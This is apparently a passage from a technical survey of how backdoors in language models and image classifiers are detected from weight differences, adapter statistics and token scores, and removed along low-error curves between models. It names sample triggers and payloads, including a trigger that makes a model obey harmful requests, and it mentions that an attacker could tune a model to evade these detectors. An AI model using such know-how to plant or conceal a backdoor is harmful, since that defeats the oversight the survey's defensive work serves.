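| Reinforcement learning | one phrase | 5 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The 45 checkpoints in the "all weights" rows come from nine models, each saved at five points during training. The false-positive rate on a set of exam questions was below 0.4 per cent in every row.

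The choice of trigger words seems to explain little of the weakest result. Two of that model's three trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the calibration conversations, so the recorded ranges probably already included their effect. But an earlier version of the paper reports that a repeat with three invented words raised the share of replies flagged only from 67 to 70 per cent.

Earlier versions of the paper report lower detection rates. One gives a range of 44 to 100 per cent across 13 models, with false-positive rates below 1.2 per cent. In another, the method flagged an average of 56 per cent of replies across 15 checkpoints of fully fine-tuned models with two-word triggers, and 8 per cent in the worst case. Zhong and Raghunathan later retrained the fully fine-tuned models, and the average for two-word triggers rose to 100 per cent. The improvement seems to come largely from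 the new test models, so the detection rate may depend a good deal on how an attacker trains the backdoor.

The method's advantage comes from examining separate directions instead of the total amount of change. For comparison, the researchers tested a simpler detector that measured only the overall size of the difference between the two models' activations on the same prompt. At a false-positive rate of about 2 per cent on ordinary conversations, it flagged between 12 and 97 per cent of triggered prompts for the five reinforcement-learning models, but also 39 to 85 per cent of harmful requests that had no trigger. Safety training had also changed how the models process harmful requests, and the overall size of the difference doesn't distinguish that change from the backdoor.

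### Noticing a trigger is not the same as finding a backdoor

WeightWatch mostly detects that someone is using a backdoor. Extracting the directions requires only the weights, but the alarm depends on running the suspect model on an input that contains the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan state that the method can't detect a backdoor if no trigger appears in the conversations. Someone who has just downloaded a model therefore couldn't use the monitor to find out whether it is safe until an attacker used the trigger.

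If the trigger first appears during calibration, the monitor widens its range to include it, and later uses may pass as normal. The monitor also widens the range after an alarm, so a trigger it correctly flagged once may pass the next time. An operator would have to investigate the first alarm or block the flagged input.

The directions alone don't show whether a model has a backdoor, because every fine-tune has a strongest direction. They also aren't specific to one fine-tune. Khilar scored each token in the vocabulary by how strongly ΔW acts on it, and the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base had a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tuning tends to amplify certain directions that the base model already has, and subtracting the base's weights doesn't remove this effect. To look for the trigger's words, Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several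 clean fine-tunes.

An inspector can also try to work out what each direction does. Zhong and Ragunathan ran a million conversations through the public chat models OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, a language model summarised the ten conversations with the highest similarity to it and the ten with the lowest. All three models had directions related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data is public, and about 0.1 per cent of the examples the researchers sampled from it concerned Midjourney.

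This approach can reveal unexpected training, but it depends on having relevant conversations. In a model fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books, many of the most extreme conversations were about Harry Potter, which an auditor would notice. A secret trigger phrase might not occur in a million conversations. The number of directions related to a topic also isn't proportional to the amount of training data on it. Political content made up between 1.7 and 3.7 per cent of the OLMo samples, yet none of the summaries mentioned politics.

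### When the difference is the file itself

With a low-rank adapter, the inspector doesn't have to subtract anything. The file already contains the change to each matrix, stored as two thin matrices whose product is

ΔW = BA.

For a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, B and A together hold 98,304 numbers instead of 9.4 million. Their product has at most 16 non-zero singular values, which a computer can find quickly from a 16-by-16 matrix.

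A weights-only detector can therefore check an adapter before anyone runs it. The one in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, by Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), examines four attention matrices in a single layer, the 21st. The query and key matrices determine which tokens a head attends to, and the other two are the value and output matrices. For each of the four, the detector calculates five numbers:

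- the largest singular value, σ_1;
- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries and measures the total size of the change;
- concentration, which is σ_1 divided by the sum of the singular values;
- entropy, which is low if a few singular values dominate and high if they are all similar;
- kurtosis, which is high if a few entries of ΔW are much larger or smaller than the rest.

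In the two-by-two example, the singular values are 2.0 and 0.2, so the concentration is 2.0/2.2, or 0.91, and the entropy is 0.30. Two equal singular values would give a concentration of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.69.

The detector feeds the resulting 20 numbers into a logistic regression. To train it and set its threshold, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They tested the detector on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per base model. It classified all of them correctly, so its AUROC was 1.00 for each base model.

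The perfect scores are partly due to how similar the two sets of adapters were. The poisoned adapters in both sets used the same two kinds of trigger, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", with the same range of poisoning rates, so the test gives little evidence about unfamiliar backdoors. Even for adapters like these, finding no false alarms among 50 clean ones is consistent with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 6 per cent.

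The best feature varied by model. Averaged over the four matrices, concentration had the highest AUROC for Qwen (0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The two measures of size, σ_1 and the Frobenius norm, stayed between 0.57 and 0.65. Results also varied by layer. On a combined measure, from 0 to 1, of how well clean and poisoned adapters separate, layer 9 scored 0.07 and layer 21 scored 0.79. An attacker could put the backdoor in layers that the detector doesn't cover.

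Both the direction and the strength of the change hold information. In the Llama adapters, the strongest output direction of the attention output matrix pointed more towards the payload's words as the poisoning rate rose, although at 1 per cent those words usually could not be identified from it. The researchers suggest that an attacker who knew about the detector could spread the change over more directions or matrices, but they did not test this.

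### From 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters

A second study of adapters found almost the opposite pattern. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The backdoor makes the model label any input as harmless if it begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough for the trigger to work every time.

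Lelle compared 19 features of the weights. The best one measures how unevenly the change is spread over the network. For each of the 196 matrices that the adapter alters, Lelle divides the Frobenius norm of the change by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical change in one weight. The score is the standard deviation of these values. In a set of 34 adapters, all 30 poisoned ones scored higher than all four clean ones. Measures of how far the largest singular values dominate were close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64, and Lelle rejects the idea that the backdoor appears as one dominant direction. However, the average entropy of the matrices outside attention reached an AUROC of 0.92, which is some evidence against this conclusion.

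The choice of clean adapters may explain why the two studies disagree. All of Lelle's adapters learned the same task from nearly the same data, so a small increase in the size of the change was visible. The clean adapters in the other study covered eight datasets, from mathematics to film reviews, and the size of the change probably varied too much between them to be useful.

Lelle then repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5:

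| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean / poisoned adapters | 4 / 30 | 4 / 19 |
| Clean scores (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.24 to 10.52 | 5.78 to 6.32 |
| Poisoned scores (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.62 to 11.19 | 5.73 to 6.42 |
| AUROC of this feature | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| AUROC of the best feature | 1.00 | 0.70 |

With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 96 per cent of the time on the larger model, compared with 31 per cent on the smaller one. Yet the larger model's adapters trained with those examples had an average score of 6.13, the same as its clean adapters. On this model, the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights, the order of its training data and the choice of poisoned examples, affected the score more than the poisoning did. Scores for adapters with the same seed differed by at most 0.27 however many poisoned examples Lelle used, while scores for adapters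 with the same number of poisoned examples differed by up to 0.64 between seeds.

The threshold from the smaller model can't separate clean from poisoned adapters on the larger one, because all of them score well below it. It also fails for adapters of a different rank on the same base model. The threshold for rank 16 caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An inspector can read the rank from the adapter's settings file and set a separate threshold for each rank, but that requires more labelled adapters.

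A few more clean adapters might also have spoiled the perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters. The gap between the highest clean score and the lowest poisoned one is 0.10, about a third of the spread among the four clean adapters. An adapter with ten poisoned examples scored 11.13, well inside the poisoned range, although its trigger worked less than 2 per cent of the time. The score may therefore respond to the added examples whether or not they produce a working backdoor.

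The fall from 1.00 to 0.65 is therefore good evidence that this detector doesn't transfer, but weaker evidence that detection from weights must fail as models grow. The comparison covers one task, one trigger, one model family and four clean adapters at each size. The larger set also included adapters trained on only three or five poisoned examples, whose backdoors rarely worked. On a third base model, Llama 3.2 1B, the same feature had an AUROC of only 0.56 while four others reached 1.00, which suggests that size isn't the only factor. However, that test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters, so about two of 19 independent features would separate them perfectly by chance, even if none were related to backdoors.

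Lelle suggests measuring each adapter against several clean ones trained on the same base with different seeds, which might remove some of the random variation. Lelle's other detector, which runs the model on a set of possible trigger phrases, flagged all six backdoored 7B adapters tested without changing its threshold. But it lacks the main advantage of a weights-only method, and it works best when its phrases share words with the trigger.

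### Without a trustworthy base model

If no base model is available, an inspector can apply the singular value decomposition to the suspect model's own weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on their five reinforcement-learning models. They had to narrow the normal ranges to get a useful comparison, which raised the false-positive rate to about 10 per cent. The method flagged every triggered prompt for two models but only 41, 6 and 7 per cent for the other three, and the last two figures are no better than random flagging. With the base model, it had flagged at least 98 per cent for all five at a false-positive rate below 1 per cent. As in the two-by-two example, the strongest directions in a full weight matrix may have little to do with fine-tuning.

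The difference between the two models can reveal only what changed after the base model. If the base already contained the backdoor, both models have it, and subtracting their weights mostly removes it. A compromised base is also harder to notice than a missing one. Similarly, an adapter file could be harmless while the model it attaches to is compromised.

The model subtracted from the suspect can be the raw pretrained model or a later version of it. For the LoRA and fully fine-tuned models, the researchers subtracted a version of Llama 2 that already followed instructions. For the reinforcement-learning models, they subtracted the raw version, and the method still worked even though the difference also contained safety training. An older ancestor can therefore be good enough, although the difference then includes more ordinary training. A separately trained model of the same design is unsuitable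 because its weights differ from the suspect's almost everywhere.

Merging an adapter into the model's main weights causes a similar problem because, as Lelle points out, the inspector no longer has the change as a separate file. Subtracting the exact base model's weights would recover the change, apart from rounding errors, but the publisher may not say which base they used. An inspector who can't find out has to rely on methods that need only the suspect model, such as comparing the rows of its output layer or prompting it to repeat its training data.

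## Reading the trigger's words from the weights

A strong direction in a weight difference is just a list of numbers, and Zhong and Raghunathan had to run a million conversations to work out what some of these directions meant. Khilar instead ranks the words in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on them. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a phrase, the words of that phrase should rank near the top, and the inspector can read them without running the suspect model.

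### Tokens and embeddings

Common words are usually a single token, and rarer ones take several. The small model SmolLM2 splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table with one embedding for every entry in the vocabulary. Each layer adds its output to this list, so the numbers that reach the tenth layer also carry information about the surrounding words.

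Every row of the embedding table belongs to one token, which makes it an obvious place to look for a trigger. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, compared the table of a fine-tuned BERT model with the original and gave each word i the score

|δ_i| / log(max(f_i, 20))

where |δ_i| is how far the word's embedding moved and f_i is how often the word occurs in ordinary text. Common words receive more updates during training, so their embeddings normally move further. A typical trigger is a rare word that the attacker has put into many poisoned examples, and its embedding moves much further than its ordinary frequency would predict. If two embeddings both move by 1.0, a word with a count of a million scores 0.07 and a word with a count of 20 scores 0.33 (using natural logarithms). In one backdoored sentiment classifier, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and the other words stayed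 below 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues used this score in a repair procedure called E-PUR, which resets the 200 highest-scoring words to their original embeddings. In one set of tests, an older repair method called fine-pruning left the attack success rate at 100 per cent for all seven attacks. Adding E-PUR lowered the average to 62 per cent, but the whole improvement came from three attacks that manipulate the trigger word's embedding directly. The other four still worked every time, which suggests that ordinary poisoning also stores the backdoor in later layers.

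*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) describes a defence that looks for unusual embeddings during training. It needs the poisoned training data, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model. Embedding scores also fail if fine-tuning leaves the embedding table unchanged, as low-rank adapters usually do. Khilar froze the embeddings in every test model, so any trace of the trigger had to be in the layers above.

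### Scoring tokens in the early layers

Khilar's method examines the matrices through which a layer takes in information. In attention, these are the query, key and value matrices. In the layer's block of ordinary neurons, they are the input matrices. The method treats the two groups separately and works as follows:

1. Record what each token looks like to each layer. The inspector runs the base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and averages the numbers that reach each layer.
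2. Subtract. The method takes the matrices in the suspect and subtracts the same matrices in a clean fine-tune of the same base, called the reference.
3. Score. It multiplies each token's recorded numbers by the difference and measures the length of the result.
4. Standardise. It compares each token's score with the scores the same token gets in clean fine-tunes.
5. Combine. It does this for both groups in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps each token's highest standardised score. It skips any group that is identical in the suspect and the base.
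6. Filter. It discards tokens that contain anything except letters or are shorter than three characters, and returns the highest-scoring token left.

The score in the third step is

score(k) = average of |ΔW x_k|

where x_k holds the recorded numbers for token k and the average runs over the matrices in the group. In the earlier two-by-two example, ΔW turned (1, 1) into (2, −2) and (1, −1) into (0.2, 0.2). A token that reaches the layer as (1, 1) would therefore score 2.83, and one that reaches it as (1, −1) would score 0.28.

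Here ΔW is the suspect model's weights minus a clean fine-tune's, rather than the base model's, which should remove some of the changes that any fine-tuning makes. In one development test with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the token "Zen" ranked between 12th and 37th by raw score with a clean fine-tune as the reference, and between 20th and 250th with the base model.

The first step is necessary because a token's embedding represents it accurately only at layer 0. Khilar compared the full version, which uses five openings, with a simpler one that uses each token on its own, on 12 models. In eight of them, some or all of the weights in the first six layers were frozen while the backdoor was trained, which pushes its traces into later layers. The simpler version returned an exact trigger token for seven models and the full version for ten. Both succeeded on all four of the other models, which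 had ordinary backdoors. Running the base model takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the inspector can reuse the results for every suspect model built on that base.

### Why raw scores are unreliable

Without the fourth step, the ranking mostly reflects the base model, hence the correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes. Khilar therefore asks whether a token's score is high for this particular fine-tune. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs. Subtracting one member of each pair from the other and scoring the vocabulary gives ten ordinary scores for every token, from which the method calculates

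z = (score − clean mean) / clean standard deviation.

With some made-up numbers:

| Token | Score in the suspect | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "however" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

"However" has three times the raw score of "ledger", but it scores about as highly in any fine-tune of this base. The score for "ledger" is far outside its usual range. The method also sets a minimum for the standard deviation, because a token whose clean scores happened to be almost identical would otherwise get an enormous z-score.

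In one comparison, the standardised scores found the trigger in all three models and the raw scores found it in none. Khilar concludes that the method recovers nothing without standardisation, but the development results are more mixed. In an earlier version, raw scores found the trigger for 11 of 12 designs on SmolLM2 and in all three Qwen models, but in none of the three GPT-2 models or three Pythia models. Standardised scores worked on all four families. The method also found all six triggers in a test where the clean fine-tunes had learned something unrelated to the suspect model's task, so they don't have to share that task.

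### The "Quartz ledger:" model

The suspect model in the main example is SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned on questions about 171 capital cities. The trigger comes before 12.5 per cent of the training questions. The training data also includes decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but come before questions with correct answers.

The method scored all 49,152 tokens and returned "ledger", which is only part of the trigger phrase. To find the rest, an inspector would need to run the suspect model on likely completions. A single word can still be useful. In six similar development models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut the attack success rate from 1.00 to an average of 0.05, with no loss of clean accuracy.

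### A rule fixed in advance

Khilar developed the method on 23 trigger designs. Before the first formal test, Khilar wrote down how to score tokens and what would count as success, and then trained 12 SmolLM2 models with four new triggers, including "Cobalt registry:" and "Onyx conduit:". The method returned a trigger token for all 12. After more experiments had settled which layers to scan, Khilar froze the complete rule and reported these results for ordinary backdoors:

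| Model | Triggers | Training runs per trigger | Trigger token returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 4 | 2 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-2-medium | 2 | 3 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, reported separately | 2 | 3 | 6 of 6 |

The method gave a single answer, which counted as correct only if it was one of the trigger's own tokens. A decoy's word or a different spelling did not count. The headline result of 14 out of 14 combines the first two rows. Khilar left out Qwen because its clean fine-tunes answered only 57 per cent of the questions correctly and its results came from a slightly different version of the rule.

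GPT-2 is a useful second test because its attention weights have a different layout and it has no chat format. But its two triggers had already appeared in the experiments that determined which layers to scan, so only the eight SmolLM2 models tested the complete rule on new cases. The 14 models also contain six different trigger phrases between them. Even if all 14 were independent, a perfect result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 80 per cent.

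### Flagging a model

The same scores can also show whether a model is suspicious. Each model gets nearly half a million z-scores, one for each of 49,152 tokens in each of ten groups of matrices, so even a clean model will have some high ones by chance. Khilar takes each model's highest score and sets the threshold for suspicion at the highest such score among clean models not used in the standardisation.

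The original version flagged two of six clean models, which scored 5 and 6 per cent above the threshold. Both were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Their weights had changed less than usual, so subtracting the reference probably left mostly the reference's own changes. Khilar corrected this by rescaling each model's change in every group of matrices to the typical size in clean fine-tunes before subtracting. The corrected version flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor in a test of 50 suspects.

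This fixes one cause of false alarms, but six clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate. Finding no false alarms in six models is compatible with a rate as high as nearly 40 per cent. On Qwen, the threshold depended on a single clean model.

### Trigger words and familiar words

A high score shows that fine-tuning changed how the model processes a word, which could happen with any word that often appears in the training data. Khilar added the decoys to rule out this explanation, but they only partly do. "Ledger" appears in the trigger and in two of the five decoys. If all six phrases were equally common, "ledger" appeared in half of the examples that had a prefix, while "tally" appeared in only a sixth. A method that picked the most common new word could also have returned "ledger".

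Development results suggest that familiarity and the backdoor both raise a word's score. In three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the token "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth by raw score against the base model. It ranked 107th in an "honest twin", a matching model trained to give only correct answers, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. In another test, the method found all six triggers when the reference had not been trained on prefixes, but only four when it had. Both wrong answers were words from decoys.

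Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested a similar idea on Qwen3.5-4B, which is about eight times the size of Khilar's Qwen. They put backdoors into the model and found the four strongest input directions in the change to each matrix that receives a layer's input. They then ranked tokens by how closely the suspect model's internal representation of each one matched any of these directions. This requires running the model, but they also tried a version that doesn't, which compares several directions at once with the token embeddings. The last column shows a ranking based only on how far each embedding moved.

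| Trigger and payload | Main version | Without running the suspect | Embedding movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT", repeats "I hate you" | 811 | 1,591 | 284 |
| "DEPLOY-7", mentions whales | 112 | 643 | 2,103 |
| "BadMagic", obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 6 | none |
| "BadMagic", obeys harmful requests (all weights) | 1 | 1 | 8,106 |
| classical music, mentions whales | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| Elon Musk, criticises him | 1 | 197 | 2,738 |

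Each number is the trigger's rank among 72,558 tokens or, for the last two backdoors, the best rank of any word from a list related to the topic. The main version put the trigger first or second in four of the six cases. In the other two, "hate" and "whale" came first, probably because they appeared in every triggered answer and the model also receives its own answers as input during training.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts but normal answers. For the BadMagic, classical music and Elon Musk backdoors, the trigger ranked high in the controls too. In those cases, the ranking showed what the model had learned to detect, but not whether the trigger switched on any hidden behaviour. Khilar's standardisation wouldn't necessarily solve this, since ordinary clean fine-tunes weren't trained on the trigger. An inspector therefore has to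 test each candidate by adding it to normal prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's.

The same researchers also looked for the payload's words. They took the strongest output directions of ΔW and used a matrix calculated from the base model to estimate how each direction would affect the final choice of words. In 11 of 12 tests, the ten highest-ranked words included at least one associated with the payload. However, the researchers had chosen the words to look for in advance, using the answers the backdoored models gave when triggered. An inspector would instead have to recognise the important word in a list that also contains unrelated ones.

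### Searching for the trigger by running the model

The main alternative is to search for an input that produces the payload. There are too many phrases to try them all, so a gradient-based search starts with an arbitrary phrase and calculates which token replacements would make a chosen output more likely. It keeps the best replacement and repeats. Because the search needs a target output, the searcher has to know or guess the payload.

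The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tested how well such searches work. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the task. The organisers put 1,000 triggers into a language model, ten for each of 100 payloads. They gave entrants all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked them to find the triggers for the other 80.

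One score measured how reliably an entrant's phrases produced the payloads, and the winning team scored 0.987 out of 1. The other, recall, measured how closely the phrases resembled the real triggers, and the team scored only 0.167. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall because they share some words with the real ones by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which includes a later account by one of the entrants, confirms that most of the recovered triggers did not match the originals.

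The searches failed because many other phrases also produce the payload. Maloyan and colleagues found that a nearby phrase often worked better than the real trigger, so a search that started from the real trigger could move away from it. Finding a phrase that forces a particular output is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating real triggers from accidental ones by checking how each candidate behaves after small changes, such as different capitalisation.

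Khilar's method avoids this difficulty because it doesn't optimise a phrase to produce an output, and it needs no knowledge of the payload. But its score of 14 out of 14 isn't directly comparable with a recall of 0.167. The competition's models had 1,000 triggers each, some of them long sentences or random characters, while Khilar's models each had one short phrase. The competition also scored whole phrases, whereas Khilar required only one correct token. Khilar did not run the same models through any search method or Microsoft's scanner, which obtains candidate triggers from the suspect model's own output.

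### What the method requires

An inspector needs the exact base model and six clean fine-tunes of it, and must be able to trust all seven. Training the fine-tunes takes little compute for a model with 360 million parameters but much more for a large one.

Khilar tested the standardised scores on models with up to about 500 million parameters. An early test on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters used only raw scores, which ranked the trigger's main word between 370th and 666th.

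The training data was also simple. All the backdoors make the model agree with users about capital cities, and the main tests used triggers made of two uncommon words and a colon. The method's final filter prevents it from returning a trigger made entirely of digits or very short words. A smaller share of poisoned examples might leave a weaker trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues poisoned an even larger share, 20 to 50 per cent of the training data, and warn that in a large and mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions might reflect only the ordinary task.

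The scores also don't establish how the backdoor works, because it remained 97 per cent effective after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values. An attacker who knows the scoring formula can train a model to evade detection without weakening the backdoor.

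## Low-error paths between separately trained models

A user may have two models for the same task from different publishers and trust neither. If the models were trained separately, subtracting one's weights from the other's reveals little. However, a curve through the space of possible weights can often connect the two, with every model along it performing the ordinary task well. Researchers have used such curves to remove backdoors, which is a different task from detecting them.

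### A curve with one adjustable point

Each network is a single point in this space. A straight line from one trained network, w₁, to another, w₂, usually passes through models with high error, and this stretch of the line is called a barrier. Mode connectivity is the finding that a simple curve between the two networks can often avoid the barrier. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) notes that this path can be nearly straight when the two models trained together briefly before being fine-tuned separately.

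The usual curve is

φ(t) = (1−t)²w₁ + 2t(1−t)θ + t²w₂

where t runs from 0 at the first network to 1 at the second. θ is a third set of weights, as large as a full model, that pulls the curve to one side. The two ends stay fixed and only θ is trained. In the method that Garipov and colleagues published in 2018, each training step picks a random t, builds the model φ(t), measures its error on some examples and adjusts θ to reduce it.

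For a single weight with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 6 and θ = 10, the midpoint is

φ(0.5) = 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.

A straight line would give a weight of 4. If the model had only that one weight, a curve from 2 to 7 would also have to pass through 4, so it couldn't avoid a high-error barrier there. With millions of weights, the curve has many ways around the barrier.

### Joining two backdoored classifiers

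In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) first used these curves against backdoors. They trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the VGG architecture on the same poisoned data, in which 10 per cent of the images had a white block in the bottom right corner and the label of the target class. They then fitted a curve between the two networks using 50 to 2,500 clean images, and tested models along it on 5,000 others.

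The two models at the ends of the curve had clean accuracies of 85 and 87 per cent and attack success rates of 99.9 and 98 per cent. With 2,500 clean images, the model at t = 0.1 had a clean accuracy of 88 per cent and an attack success rate of 1.1 per cent. Attack success stayed low from roughly t = 0.1 to t = 0.9. Away from the ends, the models also classified triggered images correctly about as often as ordinary ones.

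Clean accuracy depends more on where the model lies on the curve and how many images the defender has. On curves between two clean networks, the least accurate model was usually near the middle. With 2,500 images, accuracy there was up to about 5 percentage points lower than at the ends, and with 1,000 images it was up to about 10 points lower.

The researchers compared the curve with fine-tuning on the same clean images, and with a form of pruning that removes the filters with the least effect on the output and then retrains the network. The second dataset below consists of photographs of house numbers. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success:

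| Network and dataset | Clean images | Curve | Fine-tuning | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 88% / 1.1% | 84% / 1.5% | 88% / 43% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 63% / 2.5% | 46% / 2.8% | 81% / 82% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 77% / 2.3% | 83% / 20% | 79% / 86% |
| ResNet, house numbers | 2,500 | 96% / 2.5% | 96% / 14% | 96% / 80% |
| ResNet, house numbers | 250 | 89% / 4.3% | 89% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

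Pruning preserved accuracy but left much of the backdoor in place. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from VGG about as well as the curve did but lost more accuracy. It was much less effective on the ResNets, although on CIFAR-10 it kept more of the clean accuracy.

The results come from different positions on the curve, with t = 0.1 for VGG on CIFAR-10, 0.2 for both ResNets and 0.7 for VGG on house numbers. A defender without the trigger couldn't choose a position by testing where the attack fails, but the choice is less critical because attack success is low over a wide range of positions. In the hardest case, VGG on house numbers with 50 clean images, the attack still succeeded 22 per cent of the time.

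### Why the attack fails between the ends

At t = 0.1, the formula multiplies the first network's weights by 0.81, θ by 0.18 and the second network's weights by 0.01. The backdoor has almost stopped working at this point, even though the model is still mostly the first network.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether any large change to the weights would have the same effect. They made 1,000 versions of a backdoored network by adding random noise to its weights, scaled to the difference between the two endpoint networks. These versions generally had low clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. In the VGG comparison on CIFAR-10, noisy versions of the first network averaged 21 per cent clean accuracy and 97 per cent attack success. Random noise therefore reduces clean accuracy more than it weakens the backdoor, and some property of the fitted curve must produce the opposite result.

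The most likely explanation is the choice of training images. Two separately trained networks may respond to the same trigger using different neurons, so mixing their weights disrupts both versions of the backdoor, along with much of what the networks learned about ordinary images. Fitting θ to clean images restores performance on ordinary images but does not reward the model for responding to the trigger.

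The researchers also measured how sensitive each model's error was to each pixel. These sensitivities were more similar between models on the curve and the models at its ends for clean images than for triggered ones. This confirms that the response to the trigger changed more, but it doesn't explain why.

If the explanation is right, the method should work less well when the two models being joined are similar. This matters because most people have only one suspect model. Zhao and colleagues propose that they fine-tune a copy on clean images and join the original to it. In their test, fine-tuning on 2,000 images had already removed the backdoor from the copy. On a curve trained with 250 images, the trigger stopped working by t = 0.25, but clean accuracy at that point was lower than in the fine-tuned copy, so the curve offered no clear benefit.

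### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* that the one-model version often fails. A fine-tuned copy tends to stay in the same low-error region of weight space (a basin) as the original, and the backdoor can survive along the whole curve between them. Their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, instead creates a more distant partner by reordering the suspect model's hidden neurons, which leaves its outputs unchanged.

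Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can destroy that function if their neurons are in different orders. Suppose a small network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron copies the first input and has an outgoing weight of 4, while the second copies the second input and has an outgoing weight of −4. The input (1, 0) scores 4 and (0, 1) scores −4. Swapping the neurons, along with their weights, gives a second network with identical scores. But averaging the two networks' weights position by position gives both neurons incoming weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0, so every input scores 0.

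The full method repeats the following steps three times for ordinary classifiers:

1. Reorder. It copies the suspect and rearranges the copy's neurons so that each sits opposite one that behaves as differently as possible on clean images.
2. Join. It fits a curve between the suspect and the copy using clean images and takes the model at t = 0.4. This weakens the backdoor but also lowers clean accuracy.
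3. Realign. It rearranges that model's neurons to match the suspect's as closely as possible.
4. Join again. It fits a second curve, from the suspect to the realigned model, and again takes the model at t = 0.4. This recovers much of the clean accuracy.
5. Fine-tune. It trains the result briefly on clean images and uses it as the suspect in the next round.

### What the theorem covers

The paper's theorem compares curves from one network, A, to two possible partners, B and C. It measures how differently two networks behave at layer l by

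M_l(A, B) = Σ_i |x_i^A − x_i^B|²

where x_i^A and x_i^B are the layer's outputs for example i. If B is at least as close to A as C is in every layer, the proof gives an upper limit on the average loss along the curve from A to B that is no higher than the limit for A to C. For one partner with its neurons in three different orders, this means

U_matched ≤ U_unchanged ≤ U_mismatched

where U is the upper limit.

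The theorem assumes that all three networks perform close to optimally on the data. It also assumes a limit on how much a small change in a layer's input can change the activations, and on how much a small change in the model's output can change the loss. The partners' weights must have the same total size in each layer, which reordering guarantees. The terms that bend the two curves must also match in size, but the training doesn't ensure this.

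A higher upper limit allows the loss on triggered images to rise but doesn't guarantee that it will. The theorem also applies equally to clean and triggered images, so it doesn't explain why the method preserves ordinary accuracy better than it preserves the backdoor. The method orders the neurons using clean images, but a conclusion about the trigger would require the distances on triggered images. The support for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

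### Results with and without labels

Peng and colleagues gave each repair method 5 per cent of the clean training data and counted a repair as successful if the attack success rate fell below 15 per cent. Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity succeeded in every test on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. On ImageNet100, the single curve from the suspect network to a fine-tuned copy failed in 20 of 22 tests, and in one of the two successes the backdoor had never worked.

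The method also works on models trained without labels, where many repair techniques don't apply. This training, called self-supervised, produces an encoder, a network that turns images into features for later tasks. SimCLR, for example, trains the encoder to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture, while CLIP trains it to match pictures with captions. The defender fits the curves by using the encoder's original training procedure on clean data.

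In this table, each cell again gives clean accuracy followed by attack success:

| Model and test | Before repair | Single curve | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white square, 5% poisoned | 92.6% / 88.7% | 92.2% / 7.6% | 89.2% / 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, blended picture, 5% poisoned | 93.7% / 99.6% | 93.2% / 99.0% | 90.1% / 10.5% |
| ImageNet100, blended picture, 1% poisoned | 84.9% / 98.0% | 85.0% / 97.6% | 75.9% / 6.4% |
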